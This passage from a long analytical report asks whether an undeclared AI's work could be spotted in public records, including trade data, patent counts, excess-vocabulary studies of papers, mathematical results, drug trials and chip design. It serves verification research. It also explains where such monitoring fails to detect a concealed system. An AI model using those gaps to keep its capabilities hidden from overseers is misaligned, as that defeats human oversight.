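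This check would fail badly against a hidden AI. Better designs and software raise output without adding much light at night, so GDP would grow faster than brightness. Martínez would count that gap as exaggeration. Satellite data therefore could not distinguish an honest autocracy with a secret AI from a dishonest one without it.

China has stopped publishing some economic data. It suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%, and resumed it months later with a new method that excluded students. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of series, including figures on land sales and cremations. The missing figures mostly concern bad news, such as the property slump, so their disappearance is weak evidence of secret technology. But it leaves outsiders with fewer independent series to combine, the method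 Kahn and Rich used to detect the American boom early.

### What export records add

Exports are harder to invent because two governments record each shipment. They can also show which products a country has become better at making, something GDP cannot do. The standard measure, which the economist Béla Balassa proposed in 1965, is revealed comparative advantage:

revealed comparative advantage = (product's share of the country's exports) ÷ (product's share of world exports)

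If machine tools make up 6% of a country's exports and 2% of the world's, the value is 3. A value above 1 means that the country specialises in the product. Dividing the country's share of world trade in machine tools by its share of all world trade gives the same result, which makes the measure useful in a boom. If the world buys twice as many machine tools and every country keeps its share of the market, the value hardly changes, so a large rise suggests that the country has won customers from its rivals.

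Revealed comparative advantage is a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports. It doesn't measure how the country won those exports. A subsidy, a cheap currency and a secret AI that does engineering work can all raise the value from 1 to 3. The value also rises for every remaining product when one of the country's other exports collapses. And customs agencies record the full price of a good, including imported parts. A country that puts $70 of foreign chips into a $100 server has added only $30, but all $100 counts towards its apparent strength in servers.

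A trading partner's import records can show whether reported exports crossed the border. In March 2013 China reported that its exports to Hong Kong had risen by about 93% in a year, far more than Hong Kong's import records showed. Companies were inventing or inflating shipments to bring money into China past its currency controls. When the authorities cracked down, growth in China's total exports fell from about 15% in April to 1% in May. An analyst who relied only on Chinese customs data would have seen a sudden gain in competitiveness that didn't exist.

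Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, even when both are honest. The importing country usually includes freight and insurance in the value and the exporting country doesn't, which alone can create a gap of 5% to 10%. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January may be counted in different years. A toy that travels from Shenzhen to Hamburg through Hong Kong may appear in China's records as an export to Hong Kong and in Germany's as an import from China.

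Tariffs can change the gap between two countries' records of the same trade. In 2017 the United States recorded a goods deficit with China of $375 billion, while China recorded a surplus of only $276 billion. By 2020 the figures were about $311 billion and $317 billion. Two Federal Reserve economists, Hunter Clark and Anna Wong, attributed much of the change to American importers who understated their purchases from China to avoid the tariffs introduced in 2018. Part of the steep fall in recorded American imports was therefore not real. An analyst needs to know the history of a trade relationship before treating a mismatch as evidence of an undeclared capability.

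Some sales leave no customs record in either country. For example, a Chinese drug company can license a new medicine to a foreign one without any goods crossing a border.

### Whether China's export surge could hide an AI

China's exports are a demanding test because their past growth didn't predict their recent growth. They grew by 5% to 6% in both 2024 and 2025, but Hürriyet Daily News' *China says 2026 trade surplus surpassed $1 tn in October* (2026) puts October's exports at $412.3 billion, up 35.2% on a year earlier. The trade surplus for the year had already passed $1 trillion.

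The main cause seems to be demand for AI hardware, as in Taiwan's boom. China Briefing's *China’s Exports in 2026* (2026) finds that chips and AI hardware led the growth, and Hürriyet Daily News also lists data-centre servers and networking equipment. Weak demand at home also contributes, as the long property slump has left households reluctant to spend. The Straits Times' *China's trade surplus soars past $1 trillion as AI boom powers exports* (2026) describes high-tech sales abroad as helping to make up for this weakness. The New Indian Express' *China records trade surplus over 1 trillion dollar for second straight year* (2026) also cites overcapacity and excess savings. Factories that can't sell everything in China sell the rest abroad, often at low prices.

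Industrial policy built much of that capacity. The European Commission investigated Chinese electric cars and in October 2024 set extra duties to offset the subsidies it had found, at 17% for BYD and 35.3% for SAIC, two of the largest makers. Even with company accounts and the ability to visit factories, its investigators took a year to examine one product.

The exchange rate is a weaker explanation for 2026. *China's foreign trade surges 31.2% in October* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, gives the growth of total trade in yuan. In dollars, both exports and imports grew by more than 35%, so the yuan must have risen by roughly 5% against the dollar over the year. A stronger yuan makes Chinese goods more expensive for foreigners and inflates growth measured in dollars, so an analyst should subtract about five points from the dollar figure before explaining the rest. But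 Chinese factory prices had been falling since late 2022, which kept the goods cheap despite the stronger currency.

Chen's article offers a further explanation, that Chinese manufacturing keeps getting better. This is the only one of the explanations that a hidden AI could be part of. To judge how much room it leaves, an analyst can split the growth in each product into two parts:

growth in exports = growth if the country had kept its share of the world market + gain from a larger share

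Suppose China sells $10 billion of network switches a year, then the world market doubles and China's sales rise to $23 billion. Rising demand accounts for $10 billion of the extra $13 billion. The other $3 billion comes from a larger market share, which subsidies, price cuts, spare factory capacity, ordinary engineering or a hidden AI could explain.

Profits can help separate these. A factory with too much capacity cuts prices and loses money, whereas one whose costs have fallen can cut prices and stay profitable. Profits at China's large industrial firms fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024, which suggests overcapacity. But the test is weak in industries as competitive as solar panels or electric cars, because rivals quickly force each other to pass savings on to customers. Profits there could fall even if a hidden AI were helping several of the firms.

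October's exports were about $107 billion higher than a year earlier. The generous estimate of what 500,000 hidden chips would produce is $375 billion a year, or $31 billion a month, which is less than a third of the increase even if China exported all of it. At the prices AI companies charge, the same chips would produce about $1.3 billion a month, or 1% of the increase. The uncertainty about how much of the increase came from demand for AI hardware is surely larger than that, so an observer could not use total exports to detect the hidden AI or rule it out.

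More detailed trade records are more promising. Countries classify traded goods under more than 5,000 common codes. If the secret catalyst in the earlier example let a plant with sales of $2 billion export 10% more, the extra $200 million a year would be about 0.004% of China's exports at October's rate, but a 40% rise in a category where China had previously sold $500 million a year. Foreign buyers would also know whether the plastic was better or only cheaper. However, an analyst who followed all the codes would find many 40% rises every year that were unrelated to AI, since a single new factory or contract can cause one.

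## Patents and scientific papers

Trade records can show that a plant is selling more plastic, but not how its owner learned to make it. A patent or scientific paper explains the method. If the state in the earlier example published its secret catalyst, chemists abroad could judge whether a human team was likely to have found it. But publication might take years, or never happen.

### From the laboratory to the public record

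Suppose a laboratory finds the catalyst in January 2027 and applies for a patent in July, after six months of tests. Patent offices publish most applications 18 months after the first filing, so outsiders could read this one in January 2029. An American applicant who doesn't seek patents abroad can ask the US office to publish nothing until it grants the patent, which takes longer. The office's director told Congress that the average wait was 22.2 months for an examiner's first response and 27.9 months for a final decision (Squires, 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). At that pace, the office would grant the patent in November 2029, almost three years after the discovery.

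A scientific paper can appear much sooner, within days if the scientists post a preprint. But inventors who want a patent usually have to file before they publish, because most countries refuse patents on ideas that are already public. For this reason, *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) calls patents an early indicator of a country's technical work. Outsiders still can't see an application until the 18 months are over.

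Governments can extend the delay indefinitely. In the United States, an agency can have the patent office issue a secrecy order if it thinks disclosing an invention would endanger national security. According to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the office will not publish the application or grant the patent while the order is in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* adds that an order can cover an invention that a private company developed and owns entirely. The mildest orders only restrict exports, while the strictest classify the invention.

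The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, and *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, gives a later figure of 6,543. The US government imposed 356 new orders in 2024, up from 125 the year before. The increase does not show that military laboratories became more inventive, as they might with a hidden AI, because agencies may have reviewed more applications or applied a stricter standard, and the published figures do not describe the inventions. Only about one new application in 1,300 led to an order in 2024. None of the 356 orders applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 in 2023, so the system probably hides few discoveries that companies fund themselves.

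Companies can keep a discovery private more simply by not applying for a patent. A patent gives its owner about 20 years of exclusive rights in exchange for explaining how the invention works. That exchange makes little sense for a catalyst that never leaves the reactor, because rivals who buy the plastic may be unable to work out how the plant made it. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories in the 1990s and found that firms in most industries relied on secrecy and on being first to market more than on patents. The owner of an undeclared AI who patented nothing would therefore be behaving like many ordinary manufacturers.

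### Why patent counts mislead

An owner who patented a hidden AI's inventions would barely change the total number of patent applications. Applicants worldwide filed a record 3.9 million in 2025, up 6%, according to *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026), the annual report of the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) attributes 1.9 million of them to China and 489,766 to the United States. If a hidden AI gave a Chinese owner 1,000 patentable inventions in a year, they would make up about 0.05% of the country's applications.

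Many of the other applications have little to do with discovery. The firms in the 1990s survey also patented to block rivals and to have something to bargain with if a rival sued. Chinese local authorities long paid applicants to file, and Guan (2025) warns that rewarding quantity encourages superficial patents. In January 2021, China's patent office announced that subsidies for applications would end by that June and all remaining patent subsidies by 2025 (Schwegman, Lundberg & Woessner, *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies*, 2021).

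Changes in Chinese policy affected patent counts unevenly. Applications to China's patent office fell by about 9% in 2019, when the authorities tightened the rules. After the government cancelled the subsidies, Chinese applicants filed less at major patent offices, according to Managing IP's *Data*. Yet total applications in China kept rising, and WIPO's *Patents highlights* reports growth of 9% in 2024, the fastest since 2018. The number of patents granted fell by 16% in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). Grants of utility models, a cheaper form of protection for minor improvements, fell by 27%. The review suggests that stricter examination and a crackdown on "irregular" applications, about a tenth of all those filed, may explain the drop. An analyst could therefore have found either a rise or a fall in Chinese invention in the same year, depending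 on which count they used.

Patent filings can also grow because AI makes applications cheaper to draft. An attorney may charge thousands of dollars to write an application, while a language model can produce a first draft in minutes, so a company can afford to file ideas it would once have dropped. Xinhua reports that applications from India rose 37.5% in 2025, to 105,163. A hidden AI inventor could cause a rise like that, but so could cheaper drafting or lower fees. India introduced lower fees for universities in 2021.

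### How long it takes to judge quality

Analysts can filter out most low-value applications by counting only inventions for which applicants seek protection abroad. This costs extra, so applicants usually do it only for inventions they consider valuable. WIPO groups applications for the same invention into a patent family. Chinese applicants accounted for nearly 70% of all families in 2022, but for only 12.4% of the families that sought protection abroad in 2020 and 2021. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets an inventor start applying for patents in many countries with one filing. Applications under the treaty rose by just 0.7% worldwide in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). A sudden rise in these applications would be more interesting than a rise in domestic filings. The treaty counts come out within months, but WIPO's data on families can lag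 by up to three years.

Important inventions tend to be cited more often by later patents, so another common measure is the number of citations a patent receives, often in the first five years after the grant. For the catalyst, that count would not be complete until late 2034, nearly eight years after the discovery. Researchers can use citations to identify low-value filings in hindsight. China IPR, a blog about Chinese intellectual property, describes a study that found fewer citations for patents filed near the end of the year, when applicants were rushing to meet government targets.

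Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy developed a measure in 2021 that uses the text of patents instead. They compared the words in each American patent since 1840 with the words in others, giving more weight to terms that had been rare until then. A patent scores highly if it differs from what came before and resembles what came after:

importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous five years

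If the similarities add up to 600 for later patents and 200 for earlier ones, the score is 3. Kelly and colleagues found that high scores predict citations and are associated with high market value. The total for earlier patents can be calculated as soon as the patent is public, so an analyst could quickly list patents unlike any before them. That list would also include nonsense, and only later inventors can show which of the new ideas were good. For the catalyst, the ten years would run to July 2037, and patent offices would not publish the last applications from that period until early 2039.

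AI drafting may distort this score too. If most inventors began using language models at about the same time, their patents would share more wording with later patents than with earlier ones. Patents from the first years of the change could then look important because of their style. Researchers have measured a similar change of style in scientific papers.

### The words that gave AI away

During the COVID-19 pandemic, demographers estimated the death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and his co-authors applied the same idea to words. They looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and found 379 that suit almost any research topic, including "delves" and "potential".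 The final version of the paper estimated that AI had helped to write at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method and applied it to the full text of 1,194,287 papers published from 2017 to 2025. It works like this:

1. For each marker word, measure the share of papers that use it at least once.
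2. Fit a straight line to that share over 2018–2022 and extend it to estimate how many papers would use the word if people had kept writing without AI.
3. Use the difference to calculate the smallest share of papers that AI must have helped to write.
4. Repeat with large sets of words, counting papers that contain any word in the set, and keep the highest estimate that is statistically reliable.

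The calculation in step 3 is:

minimum AI-assisted share = (actual share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. AI could have added the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained it, so the 17-point excess means that at least 25% of abstracts (17/67) were AI-assisted. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from a large enough set, so using many words brings the minimum close to the true share. When Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers, its estimates were within two percentage points of the true share.

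Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI had helped with 89% of the papers published in December 2025. The share for the whole year was 77%, ranging from 28% for papers whose first author worked in the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea. In passages of equal length, AI assistance was about twice as common in discussion sections as in descriptions of methods. The estimates depend on the old trend continuing, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have started to copy AI's vocabulary or to avoid it. Their figures roughly agree with surveys, one of which found that over 70% of researchers were using AI for help with writing in mid-2025.

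The method works because it has over a million papers, a known starting date and words that AI uses far more often than people do. It cannot show whether AI made the discovery. A chemist who found a catalyst without AI but asked ChatGPT to polish the article would leave the marker words, while one who wrote up a hidden AI's catalyst by hand would not. The words also don't show whether the science is good. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics papers, found that AI assistance was not simply a marker of lower quality. Finding AI discoveries in the same way would require a feature that is common in them and rare in human ones, and nobody has identified one.

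### Mathematics and algorithms

A mathematical proof needs no factory or clinical trial, and other people can check it without access to the laboratory that produced it. A proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, can be checked quickly and with little room for doubt. Mathematics and algorithms are therefore probably where a hidden AI's work could become public fastest.

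Two results from late 2026 came from models that their owners had not released. The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Since 1999 computer scientists had conjectured that any method must take exponential time, so that each added variable multiplies the work by some fixed factor. For the best proven method, that factor was about 1.31. Anthropic reported that an internal version of its model Claude found the core of a fundamentally faster algorithm on 16 October, without human input, and published the result before the end of the month. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the conjecture by its own AI, with a proof in Lean. The second result came in early December, when OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, which can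 be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

An outsider on 20 October could reasonably have believed that both companies had unreleased models somewhat better than their public ones, and that such models might solve famous problems. But there was no sign in the public record that one of the companies had just found a fast 3-SAT algorithm until that company chose to announce it.

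The announcements then gave outsiders a lower bound on the hidden models' abilities. However, Lean can check a proof but can't show who found it, so the claim that an AI did the work rests on the companies' accounts. Had either company credited the algorithm to a human employee, an analyst would have had to decide whether a person could have found it. People do sometimes make unexpected discoveries. In 2013, for example, Yitang Zhang, a little-known university lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million, which leading specialists had failed to prove. A better clue would be one organisation solving major problems in unrelated fields in quick succession. OpenAI's results on 3-SAT and on four-dimensional spheres came less than six weeks apart, and few human teams know both subjects well enough to do that. This clue is getting weaker as mathematicians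 everywhere use strong public models.

If both companies had kept quiet, 3-SAT would have looked just as it had for 27 years. Their silence would not have been evidence of a secret solution, because people would have expected the same silence if nobody had solved it. Silence is informative only when people expect papers that then fail to appear, as in 1942, when a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A company that kept a result to itself might not have kept its lead for long, though, because the two companies' models refuted the same conjecture in the same month.

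### Looking for weapons work in publications

Nuclear analysts have much more experience inferring secret work from papers. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, El Gebaly and colleagues tested software that maps links between authors, institutions and topics in databases of papers and patents. Analysts could compare the results with what each state had declared. Tabirian (2015) reported in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* that the agency was extracting authors, titles and affiliations for this purpose.

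North Korea is the most closely studied case. *Mapping the development of North Korea's domestic nuclear research networks* (Baxter, Hastings and colleagues, 2022) used articles from the country's own journals to reconstruct who had worked with whom up to 2018. The network's density, meaning the share of possible pairs of scientists who had written a paper together, rose over the years, and separate areas of nuclear research became more connected, particularly before milestones in the weapons programme.

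Baxter and colleagues already knew about the programme and the dates of its milestones. Research networks also grow denser for ordinary reasons, such as larger universities and more funding. A pattern found in hindsight does not show how often an analyst would raise a false alarm about another country. Still, the result suggests that a large weapons programme can leave a pattern in open journals even in one of the world's most secretive states.

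Individual papers can reveal more than the network. Pollack and LaFoy (2018), in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, searched papers that North Korean scientists had written with foreign colleagues since 1958. They found at least 100 with possible military uses, on subjects such as uranium purification and carbon composites. *North Korea's Science and Technology Journals* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that follows the country, describes an article about helicopter vibration that gave no information about its authors. A footnote cited an earlier paper that linked one of them to a Chinese university. His co-author there was an aerospace expert who had worked on military projects, and the technology they studied can also be used in missile launchers. This is far from proof that the North Korean worked on missiles.

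The same article describes how easily an analyst can make mistakes. In 2018, Kim Il Sung University replaced its general science journal with journals for six separate fields, and atomic science was not one of them. The university may have lost interest in the subject or moved the work elsewhere. The 40 journals available abroad are only a fraction of what North Korea publishes. Names are also hard to match, because one scientist may appear as Ri Sung Gi in Pyongyang and as S. Lee in a foreign journal.

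Newer methods process far more papers, but their designers have not shown that these methods can find a secret programme. *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (2023) sampled 531,000 papers and used keywords to select those relevant to nuclear proliferation. The keywords included "plutonium" and "centrifuge", but also "civil engineer" and "international community", which would match much unrelated work. In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) tried to infer scientists' goals from the order of their publications. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the goal that would best explain a series of choices. They tested it on 29,196 publication records for a civil nuclear technology and described the result as a proof of concept.

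These methods would probably work less well against a hidden AI. A nuclear programme needs hundreds of specialists who have trained, published and collaborated for years. The owner of a secret model needs fewer people, and a chemist who uses it may publish with the same colleagues as before. Nuclear inspectors can also check papers against a state's declaration. A paper on uranium enrichment from an institute with no declared enrichment work contradicts that declaration, however ordinary the science is. An analyst looking for hidden AI can judge only the quality of the science, unless a treaty requires states to declare which AI systems their laboratories use.

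## New drugs and new chips

A surprising drug or chip is harder to dismiss than a growth figure or a patent count, because outsiders can test the product itself. Drug companies must prove to a regulator that a medicine works before they can sell it, and anyone can buy a phone, remove the processor and measure it. But a drug usually takes more than a decade to go from first idea to pharmacy, and a new processor takes two to four years to reach a shop.

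### The stages of a drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks or activates the target, then adjust it until they have a version that seems good enough to test in people, called the candidate. After safety tests in animals, the developer asks a regulator for permission to begin trials. Phase 1 mostly tests safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug shows signs of working, often in one or two hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

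The trial figures in the table come from BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, which in 2021 analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The time to a candidate is the industry average given in *AI Meets IPF*, an account on Springer Nature Communities by the developers of an AI-designed drug.

| Stage | Usual time | Chance of passing | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5 to 4 years | Varies widely | Very little until a patent application appears |
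| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | Varies widely | Very little |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Often an entry in a trial registry |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Registry entry, often results |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Registry entry, company announcements, results |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | The regulator's decision |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.079, so about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. Phase 2 is the hardest stage because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters in patients. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that drugs fail because either the molecule or the idea about the disease is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but made very little progress on the second. The results so far mostly fit that view.

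### How openly AI-designed drugs are doing

Rentosertib can most clearly be called an AI drug, because AI identified its target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Its developer is Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong.

Insilico tested the drug in a phase 2a trial, a small, early form of phase 2. According to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF*, 71 patients at 22 sites in China received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. The average volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

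This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each group had only about 18 patients and the confidence intervals overlap widely. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives 95% intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo.

In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial that will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Approval would then come almost eleven years after Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's AI can produce a candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that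 "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Other candidates may be approved sooner. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), notes that Generate:Biomedicines began a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in December 2025. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is further ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). After 16 weeks, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival pill.

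Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found it using software that combines physics simulations with machine learning. The FDA's approval records do not classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them, so every count relies on what companies choose to disclose. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) put the number of AI drugs and vaccines that had entered trials at 75, while a later analysis found 117 and another tracker more than 173. Drugs from an undeclared AI would be missing from every count. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by October 2026.

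The best-known sign that AI helps drug development comes from phase 1 trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) estimated that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, and *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* gives the underlying count as 21 of 24. At the usual success rate of 52%, only about one set of 24 molecules in 3,500 would have 21 or more successes by chance. The improvement therefore looks real, but 24 molecules are too few to estimate its size precisely, and the data are compatible with any rate from about 68% to 97%. Some of the improvement may come from companies choosing well-understood targets. In phase 2 the success rate was only about 40%, close to the historical average.

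There is still little phase 2 evidence. Of the 117 drugs in the later analysis, 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. Some early hopes have also failed. DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, needed less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers dropped it two years after trials began. Recursion, one of the largest AI drug companies, pruned its pipeline in 2025 because of disappointing results for its lead drug, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

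### Why better discovery takes years to show

In the earlier railway example, free engineers could save no more than engineering's share of the cost. The same limit applies to time. Finding a drug candidate takes about three of the roughly 15 years of drug development, so an AI that did it instantly would save 20% of the time. Insilico says it finds a candidate in 13 months on average, which saves about 13%.

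In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system, and the others include making the molecules and testing them in cells and mice. Someone who secretly had a strong AI model would therefore also need well-equipped laboratories to discover drugs much faster.

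Scientists in other fields also find that testing holds them back. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly spend that time on more research. But about 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a smaller one.

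These are the scientists' own estimates. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The backlog is still plausible, and other researchers describe the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for science policy. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well.

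A hidden AI would add to the backlog of untested ideas, which outsiders can't see until they lead to papers, patents or products.

Approved drugs are a particularly slow and noisy sign. Suppose a hidden AI gives a country 20 extra candidates a year that are good enough to enter trials. If they pass phase 1 as often as the AI-discovered molecules did and later stages at the usual rates, about 13% will reach the market. That is fewer than three extra drugs a year, starting about a decade after trials begin. The FDA approved 37 new drugs in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024, so an analyst wouldn't notice three more.

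Trial registries would show the change much earlier. US law requires companies to register most trials from phase 2 onwards within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Many companies register phase 1 trials too, partly because leading medical journals refuse to publish unregistered ones. If a company found a candidate in 13 months and spent a year on animal tests, its first trial could appear in a registry about two years after it started using the AI. Insilico had received clearance to test 13 drugs in total by April 2026, so 20 new ones from one company in a year would stand out. Registry entries list the sponsor, the disease and the trial design, but not how the drug was discovered.

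Phase 2 results would be more informative, because an AI that understood disease should choose better targets. At the usual 29% success rate, a company running ten phase 2 trials would succeed in at least seven by luck less than 1% of the time. But if 100 companies each ran ten trials, we would expect about one of them to do that well by luck. The results would also take about eight years.

### China's licensing boom

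China's recent jump in licensing drugs to foreign companies could make an analyst suspect a hidden AI. In a licensing deal, a company sells the right to develop and market its drug. The buyer usually pays some money upfront, promises much larger payments if the drug succeeds, and gives the seller a share of any sales.

The value of China's out-licensing deals rose from $51.9 billion in 2024 to $135.7 billion in 2025, and their number from 94 to 157, according to Valencia's *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*. Their value reached nearly $110 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Wu's *China's Outbound Licensing of Novel Drugs* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *China Is Increasing Its Share of Global Drug Development* (2025) found that China accounted for half of the world's licensing by value in 2025. Chinese companies also created 46% of the new drug molecules that began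 human trials in the first half of that year. The investment bank Jefferies estimated China's share of deals in that half-year at 32%, according to Sami's *For big pharma, China is a shopper's dream* (2025), so the size of the lead depends on the measure and the period.

An analyst could easily have called the 2025 total an anomaly. Reuters' *China biotech licensing boom to hit record in 2026 as pipeline swells* (2026) reports that the value of deals by companies in greater China grew nearly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, which implies a total of about $14 billion in 2021. Extending the growth from 2021 to 2024 by one more year gives about $80 billion for 2025, and the actual figure was almost 70% higher. The analyst could have added that a secret AI capable of designing drugs would produce exactly this pattern, a surge in new molecules years before a surge in approvals.

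That conclusion would very probably have been wrong. Many of the drugs that companies licensed in 2025 were already in trials, so chemists had designed them around 2022 or earlier. To explain the boom, a secret model would have had to be years ahead of any public model at that time. The cancer antibody ivonescimab, one of the drugs that drew attention to China, entered human trials in 2019. It delayed the growth of lung cancer for longer than Keytruda, the world's best-selling medicine, in a Chinese phase 3 trial whose results appeared in 2024.

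The boom also has well-known ordinary causes, several of which began long before it:

- **Regulation.** In 2015 China's drug regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 applications and began a major reform. Since 2018 a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, whereas it often used to wait a year or more.
- **People.** Many Chinese scientists trained and worked abroad before returning to found companies. Michelle Xia, who worked in Britain and the United States, co-founded Akeso, the company that developed ivonescimab, in 2012.
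- **Trials.** Large hospitals can recruit patients quickly, and doctors and staff cost less than in the United States. Hospitals can also run small early studies on their own initiative, which gives companies human data sooner.
- **Money.** Hong Kong's stock exchange opened to biotech companies without revenue in 2018. When investors later became more cautious, selling rights abroad became an attractive way to raise cash.
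- **Buyers.** Reuters notes that global drugmakers are cutting costs as their patents near expiry, which makes cheaper Chinese drugs more appealing.

*China's innovative drugs* (Zhu, 2026) also credits supportive government policy. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, so nobody can tell whether these causes leave anything for a hidden AI to explain.

The headline figure also exaggerates the change. Upfront payments were only $7.0 billion in 2025, about 5% of the total, and most of the rest depends on trials that may fail. Caixin Global's *Chinese drugmakers strike record $136 billion in cross-border licensing deals* (2026) found that most of the exported drugs improve on existing types of treatment and few introduce a new one. That suggests skilled, fast engineering of known ideas, whereas a hidden AI with a deep understanding of biology should eventually produce more new types.

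AI openly contributed to some Chinese drugs, including rentosertib, which Insilico tested in a phase 2a trial in China. The licensing figures can't rule out that hidden AI contributed either, because they would look much the same if a secret model had designed a few dozen of the molecules.

### The stages of a chip

Chips go through fewer official checks than drugs, and outsiders see less of the work before the product goes on sale. Designers first choose the architecture, meaning the chip's processing units and memory and how they connect. They describe the circuits in code, check that the code behaves correctly, and then lay out billions of transistors and the wires between them. They send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, which are stencils for printing the circuits, and builds the chips layer by layer.

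These are rough times for an advanced processor:

| Stage | Usual time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, circuit design and checking | 12 to 18 months | Job advertisements, sometimes a product plan |
| Layout | 6 to 12 months, partly alongside the design | Almost nothing |
| Tape-out and masks | 1 to 2 months | Almost nothing |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 3 to 5 months | Almost nothing |
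| Testing and corrections | 6 to 12 months | Sometimes a leaked speed test |
| Sale | Immediate | The chip itself |

Mistakes in a chip's design can add months, because the factory has to make a corrected version. A 2024 industry survey for Siemens, which sells design software, found that only 14% of projects produced a chip that worked correctly the first time.

A hidden AI could therefore save a lot of time in chip design. But even if it cut the first two stages from 24 months to six, making and testing the chip would still take 10 to 19 months.

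### What public AI design tools achieve

Google's AlphaChip, which the company's researchers introduced in the journal *Nature* in 2021, is the best-documented AI tool for layout. It places large blocks of memory on the chip one at a time, then receives a score for the result:

score = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

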